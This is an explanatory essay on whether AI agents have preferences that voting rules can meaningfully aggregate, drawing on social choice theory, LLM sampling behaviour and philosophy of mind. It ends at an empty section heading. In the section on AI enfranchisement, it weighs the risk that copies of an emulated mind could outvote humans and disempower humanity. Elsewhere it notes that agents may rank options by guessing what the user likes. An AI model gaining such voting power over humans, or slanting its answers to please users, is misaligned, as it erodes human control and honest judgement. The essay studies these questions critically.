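# Do AI agents have preferences that a voting rule can aggregate?

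## Voting rules, ballots and AI agents

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the choices of several voters into one group decision. Social choice theory is the field that studies such procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later gave it a general mathematical framework.

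The voters in voting theory have nearly always been people, including in much of the recent work on AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI system as the voting rule and the people with an interest in it as the voters.

Engineers have meanwhile started to use AI agents as voters. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, and today it usually runs on a language model. Teams of agents often have to settle on one answer or one next step, and voting is an easy way to do so. In *AppCopilot* (2025), a system that operates mobile phones, several agents receive the same description of the phone's state, each proposes an action, and the software takes a majority vote on the type of action to carry out. *MALLM* (2025), a framework for discussions among agents, has ready-made prompts for collecting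 ballots. In one, the agent may approve as many of the listed solutions as it likes and must answer only with their numbers. In another, it must spread 10 points over the solutions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers single votes, rankings, approvals and a points ballot with up to 25 points.

So agents can vote. It doesn't follow that they prefer anything, and if they don't, it is unclear what the vote has added up.

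### Ballots, profiles and rules

A voter is anyone or anything that submits a ballot on a set of options. A ballot can be a single choice, a ranking, a set of options the voter approves, or a score for each option. The list of all the voters' ballots is called the profile. A voting rule is a mathematical function that assigns a winner or a collective ranking to each profile.

Much of the theory uses orderings, which are rankings that are complete and transitive. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. In a transitive ranking, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Three options can be ordered in six ways without ties. A voter who puts A over B, B over C and C over A does not have an ordering, because these preferences are not transitive.

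Terzopoulou (2024), in *Exploring the Intersection between Voting Theory and AI*, distinguishes a voter's preference from the ballot the voter reports. A sincere ballot reports the actual preference, and a strategic ballot misreports it to get a better result. Both definitions assume that the voter has a preference. In their 2002 survey of voting procedures, Brams and Fishburn explicitly assume that voters have clear preferences and use their ballots to get as satisfying a result as they can. The theory starts from this assumption and includes no test of whether a given voter meets it.

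The word "profile" can hide the same assumption. The teaching module *Complexities of Majority Voting* defines a preference profile as the set of orderings that voters hold, and treats ballots as what they then declare. Conflating the two is mostly harmless when the voters are people, but the dispute about AI agents is over whether they hold such orderings at all, so it is safer to use "profile" only for the ballots.

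Three rules are enough for most purposes. Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all *n* options. A ballot gives *n* − 1 points to its first option, *n* − 2 to its second and so on down to 0 for the last, and the option with the highest total wins. Pairwise majority comparison also uses rankings but compares two options at a time. A beats B if more voters rank A above B than B above A. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner.

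These rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Plurality elects A, who has the most first places (8, against 7 for B and 6 for C), even though the other 13 voters rank A last. Borda elects B, who has the highest score, 44 points to C's 38. Pairwise comparison elects C, who beats every other candidate head-to-head, including B by 11 to 10.

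Pairwise comparison may also fail to produce a winner at all. In a majority cycle, one majority puts A over B, another puts B over C, and a third puts C over A. Every single voter can have a perfectly good ordering while the group has none. (Arrow's famous theorem generalises the trouble: for three or more options, no rule that works from orderings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once.)

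### Twelve agents and three jobs

In a hypothetical example, a company runs twelve AI agents, and they must choose which of three jobs, A, B or C, to run next.

The agents run on three models. A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that training leaves behind, and many running copies can share it. Each copy, with its own prompt and conversation, is an instance. Ten of the twelve agents are instances of model X. Model Y and model Z have one instance each. Every agent gets the same request for a ranking, and these ballots come back:

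| Agents | Model | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | X | A over B over C |
| 1 | Y | B over C over A |
| 1 | Z | C over A over B |

A wins by a wide margin under all three rules. Under plurality, A gets 10 votes and B and C get 1 each. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. A gets 21 points (20 from the X ballots, none from Y and 1 from Z), B gets 12 and C gets 3. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 11 to 1 and C by 10 to 2, and B beats C by 11 to 1.

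Ten of the twelve ballots came from the same model weights, so counting one ballot per model would give three ballots instead of twelve. Nobody would think further about the count if the voters were twelve people. It would also help to know what happened inside each agent between the request and the ballot.

### How a language model arrives at a ballot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, which consists of the prompt (instructions, any assigned role, the list of jobs) and whatever the model has already generated. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two instances of model X have the same weights, so any difference between their ballots has to come from the prompt, the random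 draws, or the hardware and software that compute the probabilities.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the token naming an instance's first choice has a 70% probability of being A, 20% of being B and 10% of being C. If the software draws directly from these probabilities, three requests in ten will rank B or C first. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of A rises to about 91%, and at *T* = 2 it falls to about 52%. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 100%.

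If each of the ten instances of model X had a 70% chance of putting A first and the draws were independent, all ten would do so less than 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power is 0.028). Ten identical ballots therefore suggest either that model X puts nearly all its probability on A under that prompt, or that a low temperature has turned the ten draws into one computation repeated ten times. Neither case closely resembles ten people deciding separately.

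Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but in practice it often doesn't. In a post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

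The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. How busy the server is can therefore change the result when two options are nearly tied. When the researchers used code that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

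*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this kind of noise on several kinds of chip and found that it hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent whose probabilities heavily favour A will keep naming A, but one that is nearly balanced between A and B may switch for reasons unrelated to either job.

Users of several leading models cannot adjust temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer it, and documentation from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists it among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Newer models also tend to generate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model whose reasoning is always on. The ballot then comes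 after many random choices of wording, and an early one can in principle change the ranking.

The wording of an agent's answers can vary a lot while the substance stays the same. In the GPT-5 study, three runs of the same task each had a success rate close to 96%, and for 33 of the 43 test items the number of valid results was the same in every run. Whether a particular ranking of jobs is that stable has to be measured with repeated ballots, because a single ballot is only one draw.

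### Two senses of aggregation

There are two things one might mean by the claim that a voting rule can aggregate the agents' ballots.

Ballots pass in the weak sense when every reply has a form the voting rule accepts. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models as voters, specifies these forms. The Borda count accepts any complete ranking of the options, and approval voting accepts any subset of them, including the empty one. A reply that the benchmark's software cannot read as such a ballot counts as invalid. The Borda count can be calculated from any set of valid ballots, regardless of where they came from. Twelve voters who each rank three options, for example, can produce 6 to the twelfth power profiles, a little over two billion, and the Borda count gives a result for every one.

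A die with one of the six rankings on each face meets this standard more reliably than a language model, because every roll gives a valid ballot. A die has no preferences, so meeting the standard doesn't show that an agent has them.

In the strong sense, the ballots pass if the result deserves the same standing as a vote among those who have preferences. If twelve colleagues vote for job A, their manager has a new reason to run it, which is that most of them want it. To pass, a vote of agents must be able to supply the same kind of reason.

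A coin toss shows how much the two senses differ. Suppose ten people choose between A and B and split five to five. An eleventh ballot is decided by tossing a coin, which lands heads, and heads means A. A then has a correctly counted majority of 6 to 5. But the people were evenly divided and the coin had no preference, so the majority exists only because the coin was given a ballot. When people agree to settle a tie by tossing a coin, their agreement gives them good reason to accept the result, but they would not report it as a vote of six to five.

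The failure can be seen in the three standard arguments for majority rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice. The utilitarian argument depends on each voter gaining something when the result matches their vote. If voters have different amounts at stake, total benefit is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. A coin has no stake, so its vote should have zero weight.

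The epistemic argument rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when the vote is about a fact, such as which job would save the most money. If each voter is right more often than not and they judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. For example, eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. If each voter is right only 50% of the time, the majority is too, and adding voters doesn't help.

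The procedural argument is less help. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the votes. Majority rule would meet these conditions even if every voter were a tossed coin, because the theorem is about fairness among voters and doesn't establish who should be a voter.

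An agent that always gives the same answer, unlike a coin, can still lack preferences. A die with "A over B over C" printed on all six faces would vote exactly as the ten instances of model X do, and it would still prefer nothing. A language model is far more than a die, since its ballot depends on what the prompt says about the jobs and changes when the jobs change. That difference may be the one that matters, but showing that it does still requires an argument.

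It is also fine to count ballots in the weak sense only, as long as one is aware of doing so. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a technique called self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem from one model and combines their answers, with large gains on mathematics tests. *AppCopilot* likewise justifies its votes by accuracy. This justification depends only on how often the answers are right, so it doesn't require the samples to have preferences.

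Presenting a weak result as a strong one is misleading. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related case, in which models combine people's preferences. If those preferences are incomplete and don't determine a group choice, a model that confidently returns one anyway creates what the paper calls an "artificial consensus". The result of a vote among agents that have no preferences would be artificial in a deeper way, since there would be no preferences to combine.

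We need to answer several questions before concluding from the landslide for job A that the agents, as a group, prefer it. The questions are roughly ordered, because a bad enough answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. What does each ballot report? It could be the agent's own preference, a judgement about which job is best, or the wishes of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.
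2. What would have to be true of an agent for it to have a preference at all?
3. Who is the voter: the instance, the model, or the character, meaning the persona that the model presents in a conversation?
4. How should one ask? A ranking that flips when the prompt lists the jobs in a different order is poor evidence of anything.
5. Do an agent's answers about A and B, B and C, and A and C fit together into one ordering?
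6. Does the ranking last beyond the conversation, and does the agent act on it when it has to do the job it put first?
7. How many votes should ten copies of model X get?
8. Which voting rule, if any, asks for no more information than the agents' answers really contain?

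## What an AI agent's ballot can report

Ten instances of model X returned the ranking "A over B over C". That ranking could be the output of an engineer's formula, a statement of what the company wants, an estimate of which job will turn out best, or a report of which job the agent itself would like to do. The ballot looks the same in all four cases, but the reason for adding ballots up differs, and so does the number of votes the twelve agents should get.

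### An objective that the designer wrote

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed that software agents with different goals vote on what to do next, to reduce the need for negotiation. Each agent has a number, its "worth", for every possible state of the world they are choosing among. The agents declare their numbers, truthfully or not, and the state with the highest declared total wins.

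The tax is meant to make lying unprofitable. An agent pays only if its vote changes the winner, and it pays what the others lose from that change. In one example with five agents, the numbers from everyone except agent 2 add up to 17 for state 1 and 5 for state 3, so state 1 would win without agent 2. Agent 2's numbers change the winner to state 3, so it pays 17 − 5 = 12.

To see why honesty is the best strategy, subtract the tax from the agent's worth for the winning state. What remains is the agent's true worth for the winner, plus the others' declared total for the winner, minus a constant that the agent can't influence. The agent does best when the winner is the state with the highest sum of its own true worth and the others' declarations. If it tells the truth, the rule picks exactly that state. (A coalition of agents can still manipulate the result, as Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge.)

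But where do the true worths come from? In the paper's main example, three agents move coloured blocks around, and each has a goal arrangement. The value of a goal is the number of moves the agent would need to reach it alone, which comes to 2, 3 and 4. Ephrati and Rosenschein then try three formulas for turning a goal into worths:

- All or nothing: a state gets the goal's full value if it satisfies the goal and zero otherwise. Agent 3, with the most valuable goal, gets exactly what it wants and pays a tax of 3.
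- Partial satisfaction: a state gets credit for each part of the goal it satisfies. The same state wins, but the tax falls to 1.5.
- Future cost: a state's worth is the goal's value minus the moves still needed to reach the goal from there. A compromise state wins, one move away from everybody's goal, and nobody pays anything.

The agents and their goals stay the same, but the winner changes because the designer picked a different formula. These "true preferences" are true because the designer stipulated them. That is a normal use of the word in this kind of engineering, but it means that anyone who has read the code can predict the preferences.

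Adding up such ballots makes sense to the extent that the people who wrote the objectives care about them. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, describe an environment where each builder can design his machine as he likes, so a vote is a compromise among the builders. If a single company wrote all the objectives, the vote is just a roundabout way of applying the company's own priorities. One can find out whether a ballot is of this kind by looking in the code for the function that produces it.

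The agents in the twelve-agent example run on language models, and nobody wrote a function that assigns worths to jobs A, B and C. The nearest thing is the reward function that developers use in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the reward function scores it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to *R* × ∇ log *p*. Here *p* is the probability of the output, ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to change the weights to make that output more probable, and *R* is the reward, which sets the size and sign of the change. The reward function changes the weights only during training, so the developer of model X could delete it afterwards and the ten ballots would be the same.

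*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, is the best-known statement of this point. It argues that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that reward is not a kind of utility function, meaning a measure of how good outcomes are relative to one another. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish reinforces whatever inside it recognises rubbish and moves the agent towards it. In slides about humans and other natural agents, de Font Reaulx draws the same distinction between reward as a signal for updating and reward as the thing an agent tries to achieve.

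The claim about what trained agents value is disputed. In the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor objects that it fails even for simple training methods because of meta-learning, where training produces a learning algorithm inside the network. That inner algorithm might well pursue reward, but someone has to study the particular trained agent to find out, because the reward function alone doesn't settle it. Suppose the developer of model X rewarded it for finishing short jobs. The model could have learned to favour short jobs, jobs with short descriptions, or whichever job the person writing the prompt seems to like. It could have received high rewards in training with any of these habits, but they can lead to different ballots.

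### A principal's wishes

An agent can also vote on somebody else's behalf. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, trained to reflect its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on spending. The agents would vote on each legislative proposal. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their delegates and step in on specific matters. Lavi compares the arrangement to hiring a lawyer.

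Counting the votes is easy to justify here because the voters are people, and the agents only deliver their votes. All the usual reasons for majority rule apply to these people, the agents' principals. Each principal should get one vote, however many agents they run.

The hard question is whether the ballot reflects the principal's wishes. The proposal is a vision paper without an experiment, and it assumes that engineers will first fix problems such as errors and bias. Even then, the delegates would get most of their information from digital media, so anyone who could flood the media with falsehoods could manipulate many votes at once. A delegate must also hold information about its owner's politics, which puts the secret ballot at risk. Lavi's most pressing worry is that the people with enough power to set up the system would be giving that power away.

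*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on delegates. Each of its agents interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a group discussion. The agents send one message each per round instead of casting ballots, and a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts and revises a budget that divides all the money among four priorities.

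To find out what gives a delegate influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 of these discussions with simulated people. They scored how close the final budget came to each simulated person's own budget as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score is 80.

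Delegates had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Instructions to use specific numbers also increased their influence, and did so more when they weren't also told to exaggerate the numbers. Delegates who spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Whether a delegate argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. The other effects were statistically significant, but with nearly six thousand discussions even a small effect can be, so significance alone doesn't show that delegates with pushy prompts win a large share of the budget.

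Two people with equally strong views can end up with unequal influence because one of them wrote a better prompt or has a delegate that runs on a different model. This is a problem for anyone who wants equal representation. Ballots would remove some of these advantages, since a delegate that writes 100 words gets the same single vote as one that writes five. But the advantages can come back if the delegates discuss the options before voting.

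Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three processes: joining the discussion themselves alongside AI agents, sending a delegate, and giving their input to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Their main result is that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

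The 68% depends on the measure of satisfaction. In the questionnaire that people filled in after each process, delegates scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it, a ratio of 68%. The ratio is about 58% when people compared the three processes directly at the end, and 40% in the ratings they gave while a process was running.

Participants generally agreed that their delegate represented their opinions accurately, although one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". But people's own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points during the process in which a delegate spoke for them, so a delegate that votes based on an interview may be reporting wishes that its principal no longer has.

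A simple test for this kind of ballot is to vary the principal's wishes and the model separately. If the delegate represents its principal accurately, the ballot should change when the principal's wishes change and stay the same when a different model is given the same instructions.

As delegates, the twelve agents deserve one vote between them because they all work for one company. The two dissenting ballots would then be evidence that the company's instructions were vague or that some of the agents misread them, and the sensible response is to ask the company. If the agents worked for twelve different clients, they would deserve twelve votes, even though ten of them share the same weights, as long as each ballot accurately represented its client.

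### A judgement about what is correct

Most voting among language models today instead combines several models' answers to a question that has a right answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each question in the main benchmark has ten options. In every round, each model gives a probability for each option, and from the second round on it also sees a summary of what the others said in the previous round. The software averages the three sets of probabilities with equal weights.

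The system then has to decide whether to act on the result or pass the question to a human. Wang and colleagues first run the debate on questions with known answers and record the average probability that the models gave to the correct option. They then choose a cut-off that about 95% of the correct options clear. On a new question, the system keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, a human chooses among them.

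Suppose the cut-off is 20% and the three models give option D probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20%, and option F 10%, 30% and 70%. D averages 50% and F about 37%, so both stay and a human decides, whereas a majority vote would have chosen D, which two of the three models favour. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the remaining options include the correct one at least 95% of the time in any given round. This guarantee is an average over questions and doesn't cover stopping as soon as one option is left.

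The precaution is worthwhile because agreement among models is weak evidence that their answer is right. Of the questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended with all of them agreeing on a wrong answer. In total, 586 questions ended in a wrong consensus. The system would have called in a human for 81.9% of these, because it kept either more than one option or none. Simpler rules, such as acting only when the top option's probability is high enough, caught a similar share.

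This system doesn't require the models to want anything. The probabilities it averages are degrees of confidence, although Wang and colleagues write that averaging them preserves the intensity of the agents' "preferences", because an agent that gives an option 99% counts for more than one that gives it 60%. A doctor who is 99% sure that a patient has cancer doesn't prefer that the patient has cancer, and averaging her estimate with a colleague's doesn't take her wishes into account.

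When votes are judgements, the reason to add them up is accuracy, as in the jury theorem, so no voter is entitled to an equal vote. A model that is right far more often than the others should get more weight, and a model that adds nothing can be left out without wronging anyone.

A ballot reports a judgement if it could turn out to be wrong. Suppose the twelve agents ranked the jobs by how much money each would save, and accounts later show that C saved the most. Then the eleven agents that put A or B first were mistaken, and the single instance of model Z was right. If the agents had instead ranked the jobs by which one they would like to do, the accounts would not show that any of them was mistaken.

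### The agent's own preference

That leaves the possibility that an agent's ballot reports what the agent itself prefers. Such a preference might count for three main reasons. The agent may have welfare, so that its life goes better or worse depending on the result. The decision may affect it. Or it may have to obey the decision, in which case it arguably deserves a say.

The last two are well-known principles in democratic theory. The all-affected principle says that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, while the all-subjected principle says that everyone subject to the decision should. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that both principles rely on unstated conditions about what kind of thing the voter is.

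To qualify for a vote under the all-affected principle, an entity seems to need interests that matter for its own sake, as well as being affected by the decision. A law that regulates AI systems affects them, but a law about dams also affects rivers, and few people would give a river a vote. For Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg, having such interests means having a capacity for sentience or consciousness. They call an entity that meets this condition a patient.

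The all-subjected principle has a similar gap. Being subject to a law could mean only having legal status, which rivers in India and New Zealand already have. A stricter reading requires being able to comply with the law, which a river can't do. An even stricter reading requires being able to recognise an authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgement. All of these are conditions of agency. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that AI systems could well be affected by or subject to political decisions, but that it is far less clear whether they will ever be agents or patients in the sense that democratic inclusion requires.

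A system could meet one of the two conditions without the other. It could feel pain but be unable to understand a ballot, or reason well about the law and feel nothing. Adults are supposed to give great weight to young children's interests, but young children don't vote. So an agent's welfare is a reason to consider its interests, and giving it a vote requires a further argument.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is conscious, as far as the science of the day can tell, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of an ordinary adult. A company, OpenMind, tests her, edits her values, copies her and sells her labour. Because Emma's mind is so similar to an adult human's, she has a similar interest in taking part in the systems that shape her circumstances.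 She is subject to legal, political and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or enter into contracts of her own accord, and OpenMind doesn't let her develop political views. Bradley and Saad conclude that this disenfranchisement plausibly wrongs her.

If one accepts the description of Emma, the argument is hard to resist. OpenMind could point out that she has a good life overall, but Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't generally cancel wrongs, and people don't lose their right to vote by being happy. However, the argument depends mostly on that description. Model X isn't a copy of a human brain, so someone would have to show that it has the same interests as Emma.

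Two further replies have force even against Emma's case. One is that her maker controls what she wants. OpenMind deletes beliefs it dislikes, such as the belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, and retests her until she gives the answers it wants. Letting Emma vote would in effect give OpenMind extra votes. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that Emma's consent to her treatment is worth little if the treatment produced it. The same seems true of her ballot. Parents shape their children's politics too, but no parent can edit a child's beliefs directly and then copy the child a million times. Emma may still have a claim to a vote, but she would need protection from her maker before her vote could express it.

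OpenMind's other reply might be that treating Emma ethically risks letting unsafe emulations disempower humanity. Bradley and Saad set a very high bar for arguments that justify harming some individuals for the greater good, because many atrocities have been justified that way. That bar seems right for torture or killing. But withholding a vote is a milder wrong, and the danger from granting one is more direct, because copies of Emma could outnumber human voters and outvote them on everything. This looks like the hardest objection to answer, at least if every copy gets a full vote. It is much weaker against giving Emma a hearing or a limited share of the votes.

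A similar problem comes up when nobody is sure whether a system has interests at all. Bradley and Saad assume that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. That standard is reasonable for avoiding cruelty, which often requires little sacrifice, but it is a much weaker basis for a full vote, because each extra vote reduces the influence of voters whose interests aren't in doubt.

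Letting AI agents vote on which of three jobs to do carries far less risk than letting them vote in a general election, where people could lose control of their country. The choice also affects the agents, because they have to do the work. There are twelve votes, and A wins fairly, if each of the twelve agents has a preference of its own that deserves weight. If none does, the ballots are not votes of this kind, although they may still be useful as judgements.

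The wording of the request won't settle which it is, because an agent asked which job it would rather do may still name the job it thinks the company wants. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. An experimenter can tell the agents that the company favours C and see whether they switch to C, then tell them that B will save the most money and see whether they switch to B. Finally, the experimenter can tell them that the company has no view and that all three jobs save the same amount. If they still put A first, neither the company's wishes nor the savings can explain it. The agents might themselves prefer A, or they might have a habit of naming whichever job comes first in the list.

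## What it takes to have a preference

To tell whether an AI agent prefers a job or habitually names the first one on the list, we need some idea of what a preference is. Economists and philosophers have proposed accounts ranging from one on which almost any device that behaves consistently has preferences to one on which a language model may have none.

Each account should imply that a coin that picks A on heads and B on tails has no preference. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a harder case, because it reliably brings about one result rather than another. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat should vote, so if an account implies that it has preferences, either the account is wrong or preferences of that kind aren't enough for a vote.

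### A pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that made no assumptions about their minds. In revealed preference theory, which grew out of his work, preferring A to B just means choosing A when B is also available. The choices must be consistent, so an agent that picks A from a set that contains B must never pick B from a set that contains A. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

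With three jobs, the axiom is enough to produce an ordering. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and then must pick from all three. If it picks A, it has passed over C, which it picked when only A and C were on offer. Likewise, if it picks B, it has passed over A, and if it picks C, it has passed over B. Every choice breaks the axiom, so an agent that obeys it can't make circular choices like these.

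A language model that answers consistently therefore has preferences on this account. So does a die with the same ranking on every face, and so does the thermostat, which always turns the heating on below 20 degrees and never above. A coin fails in the long run because it lands on A on some tosses and B on others, but it can pass a short test. If somebody tosses it once for each pair of three options, six of the eight possible outcomes fit a ranking.

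The usual objection is that choices depend on beliefs. An instance might pick A over B because its prompt wrongly states that B will delete customer records. That choice doesn't show that it prefers A to B as B really is. We can't describe what the instance chose between without saying what it believed the options were, and the theory was supposed to do without beliefs.

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, replies that this objection proves less than critics think. The theorist has to use a limited amount of psychology to describe the options, here "A" and "B, which deletes records", but a preference between options described this way can still be a pattern of choice.

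That is a good defence of the theory as a tool for economists, but describing the options is much harder with AI agents. Suppose an instance always picks whichever job comes first in the prompt. If we describe the options as jobs A, B and C, its choices break the weak axiom when somebody reorders the list, but if we describe them as "the first job" and "the second job", its choices are consistent. The choices alone don't determine which description is right.

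### An overall comparison in the mind

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that preferences are mental states that help to cause choices. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because an agent always prefers something to something else, and total because it takes into account everything about the options that matters to the agent. For example, a smoker can crave a cigarette and still prefer, all things considered, not to have one.

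An agent might rate job A as the quickest, B as the most useful and C as the most interesting. It has a preference in Hausman's sense only if it combines these partial evaluations into an overall verdict. Language models that reason before answering often appear to do this, listing advantages and drawbacks for each job before stating a conclusion. But the text could be a justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway. If the agent cites A's short running time as its reason, an experimenter can change the running time from two hours to twenty and see whether A drops in the agent's ranking.

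Having a preference requires trading off one consideration against another. A coin has no considerations to trade off, and a thermostat responds to only one quantity, so neither has preferences.

This account may set too high a standard even for people. Shoppers who buy the same coffee every week have rarely considered everything that matters to them about every brand on the shelf. A defender can reply that shoppers don't have to evaluate the brands afresh each time. A shopper may have settled the matter years ago and would reconsider if the price doubled. The reply is plausible, but it makes the evaluation harder to detect and doesn't explain what would make a state inside a language model an evaluation.

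These attitudes suit voting because they are comparisons from the start. An agent's evaluations may still fail to meet the standards of completeness and transitivity. For example, an agent might have a firm overall view of how A compares with B but no view of how B compares with C.

### What best explains the behaviour

According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whether an agent has preferences depends on how it behaves, not on what is inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a rough definition on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and accurately predict what the system would do in a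 wide range of other circumstances.

People have desires because the alternative explanations of their behavior are too complicated for what they add. When a person buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of cell biology would be vastly more complicated than "she wanted coffee", without predicting enough extra to make up for it. A falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, because gravitation is at least as simple an explanation and better predicts what apples would do in other conditions.

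The coin fails this test because the hypothesis that it wants A predicts its behaviour no better than chance. The thermostat is a less clear case. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that we can ascribe beliefs and wants to machines, and that doing so is most useful when we don't understand their inner workings. He thought it was straightforward but less useful for a thermostat. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett limits this by requiring that beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. "The switch closes below 20 degrees" completely explains the thermostat's behaviour, so the thermostat has no desires under Dennett's requirement.

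Language models are better candidates than thermostats for having beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, although it is unlikely that anyone had ever called him Marion Starlight. A simple explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This conclusion is modest and rests on a couple of illustrations, and intending a name to refer to someone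 is very different from preferring one job to another.

Agents that write software are stronger evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that these agents break a large objective into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work. They also give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually starts each session without memories, and its behaviour comes from training, system prompts and user instructions, with no clear hierarchy among them.

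That an agent's goal comes from outside seems the weakest of these reasons to doubt that it has preferences. People also adopt goals because an employer asks them to, and they really do pursue them. But the source of a goal matters in a vote. If an agent wants job A only because its instructions name A, its vote gives the company no new information.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A slight change in wording can make a language model behave very differently, which is hard to explain by a single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, so a chess-playing instance wants to win at chess and has no interest in another instance's poetry. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers.

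Either reply could save the claim that language models have desires, but the second creates a problem for aggregating their preferences by vote. If an agent's underlying desire is to please the user, then its ranking "A over B over C" is a guess about the user's taste in jobs, and its only preference is for whichever ranking the user likes best.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, which suggests a way to tell a preference from a habit. If an instance wants job A to run and believes that the top-ranked job will run, it should put A at the top. If it then learns that the company will run the lowest-ranked job, it should move A to the bottom. An instance that habitually puts whichever job is listed first at the top will do so under both rules.

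An interpretation needs only enough detail to explain the agent's behaviour. Saying that the agent wants A may explain everything it does without implying anything about B and C. An interpretationist can attribute a preference ordering to the agent only if its behaviour would be hard to explain without one.

### A state that does the right work

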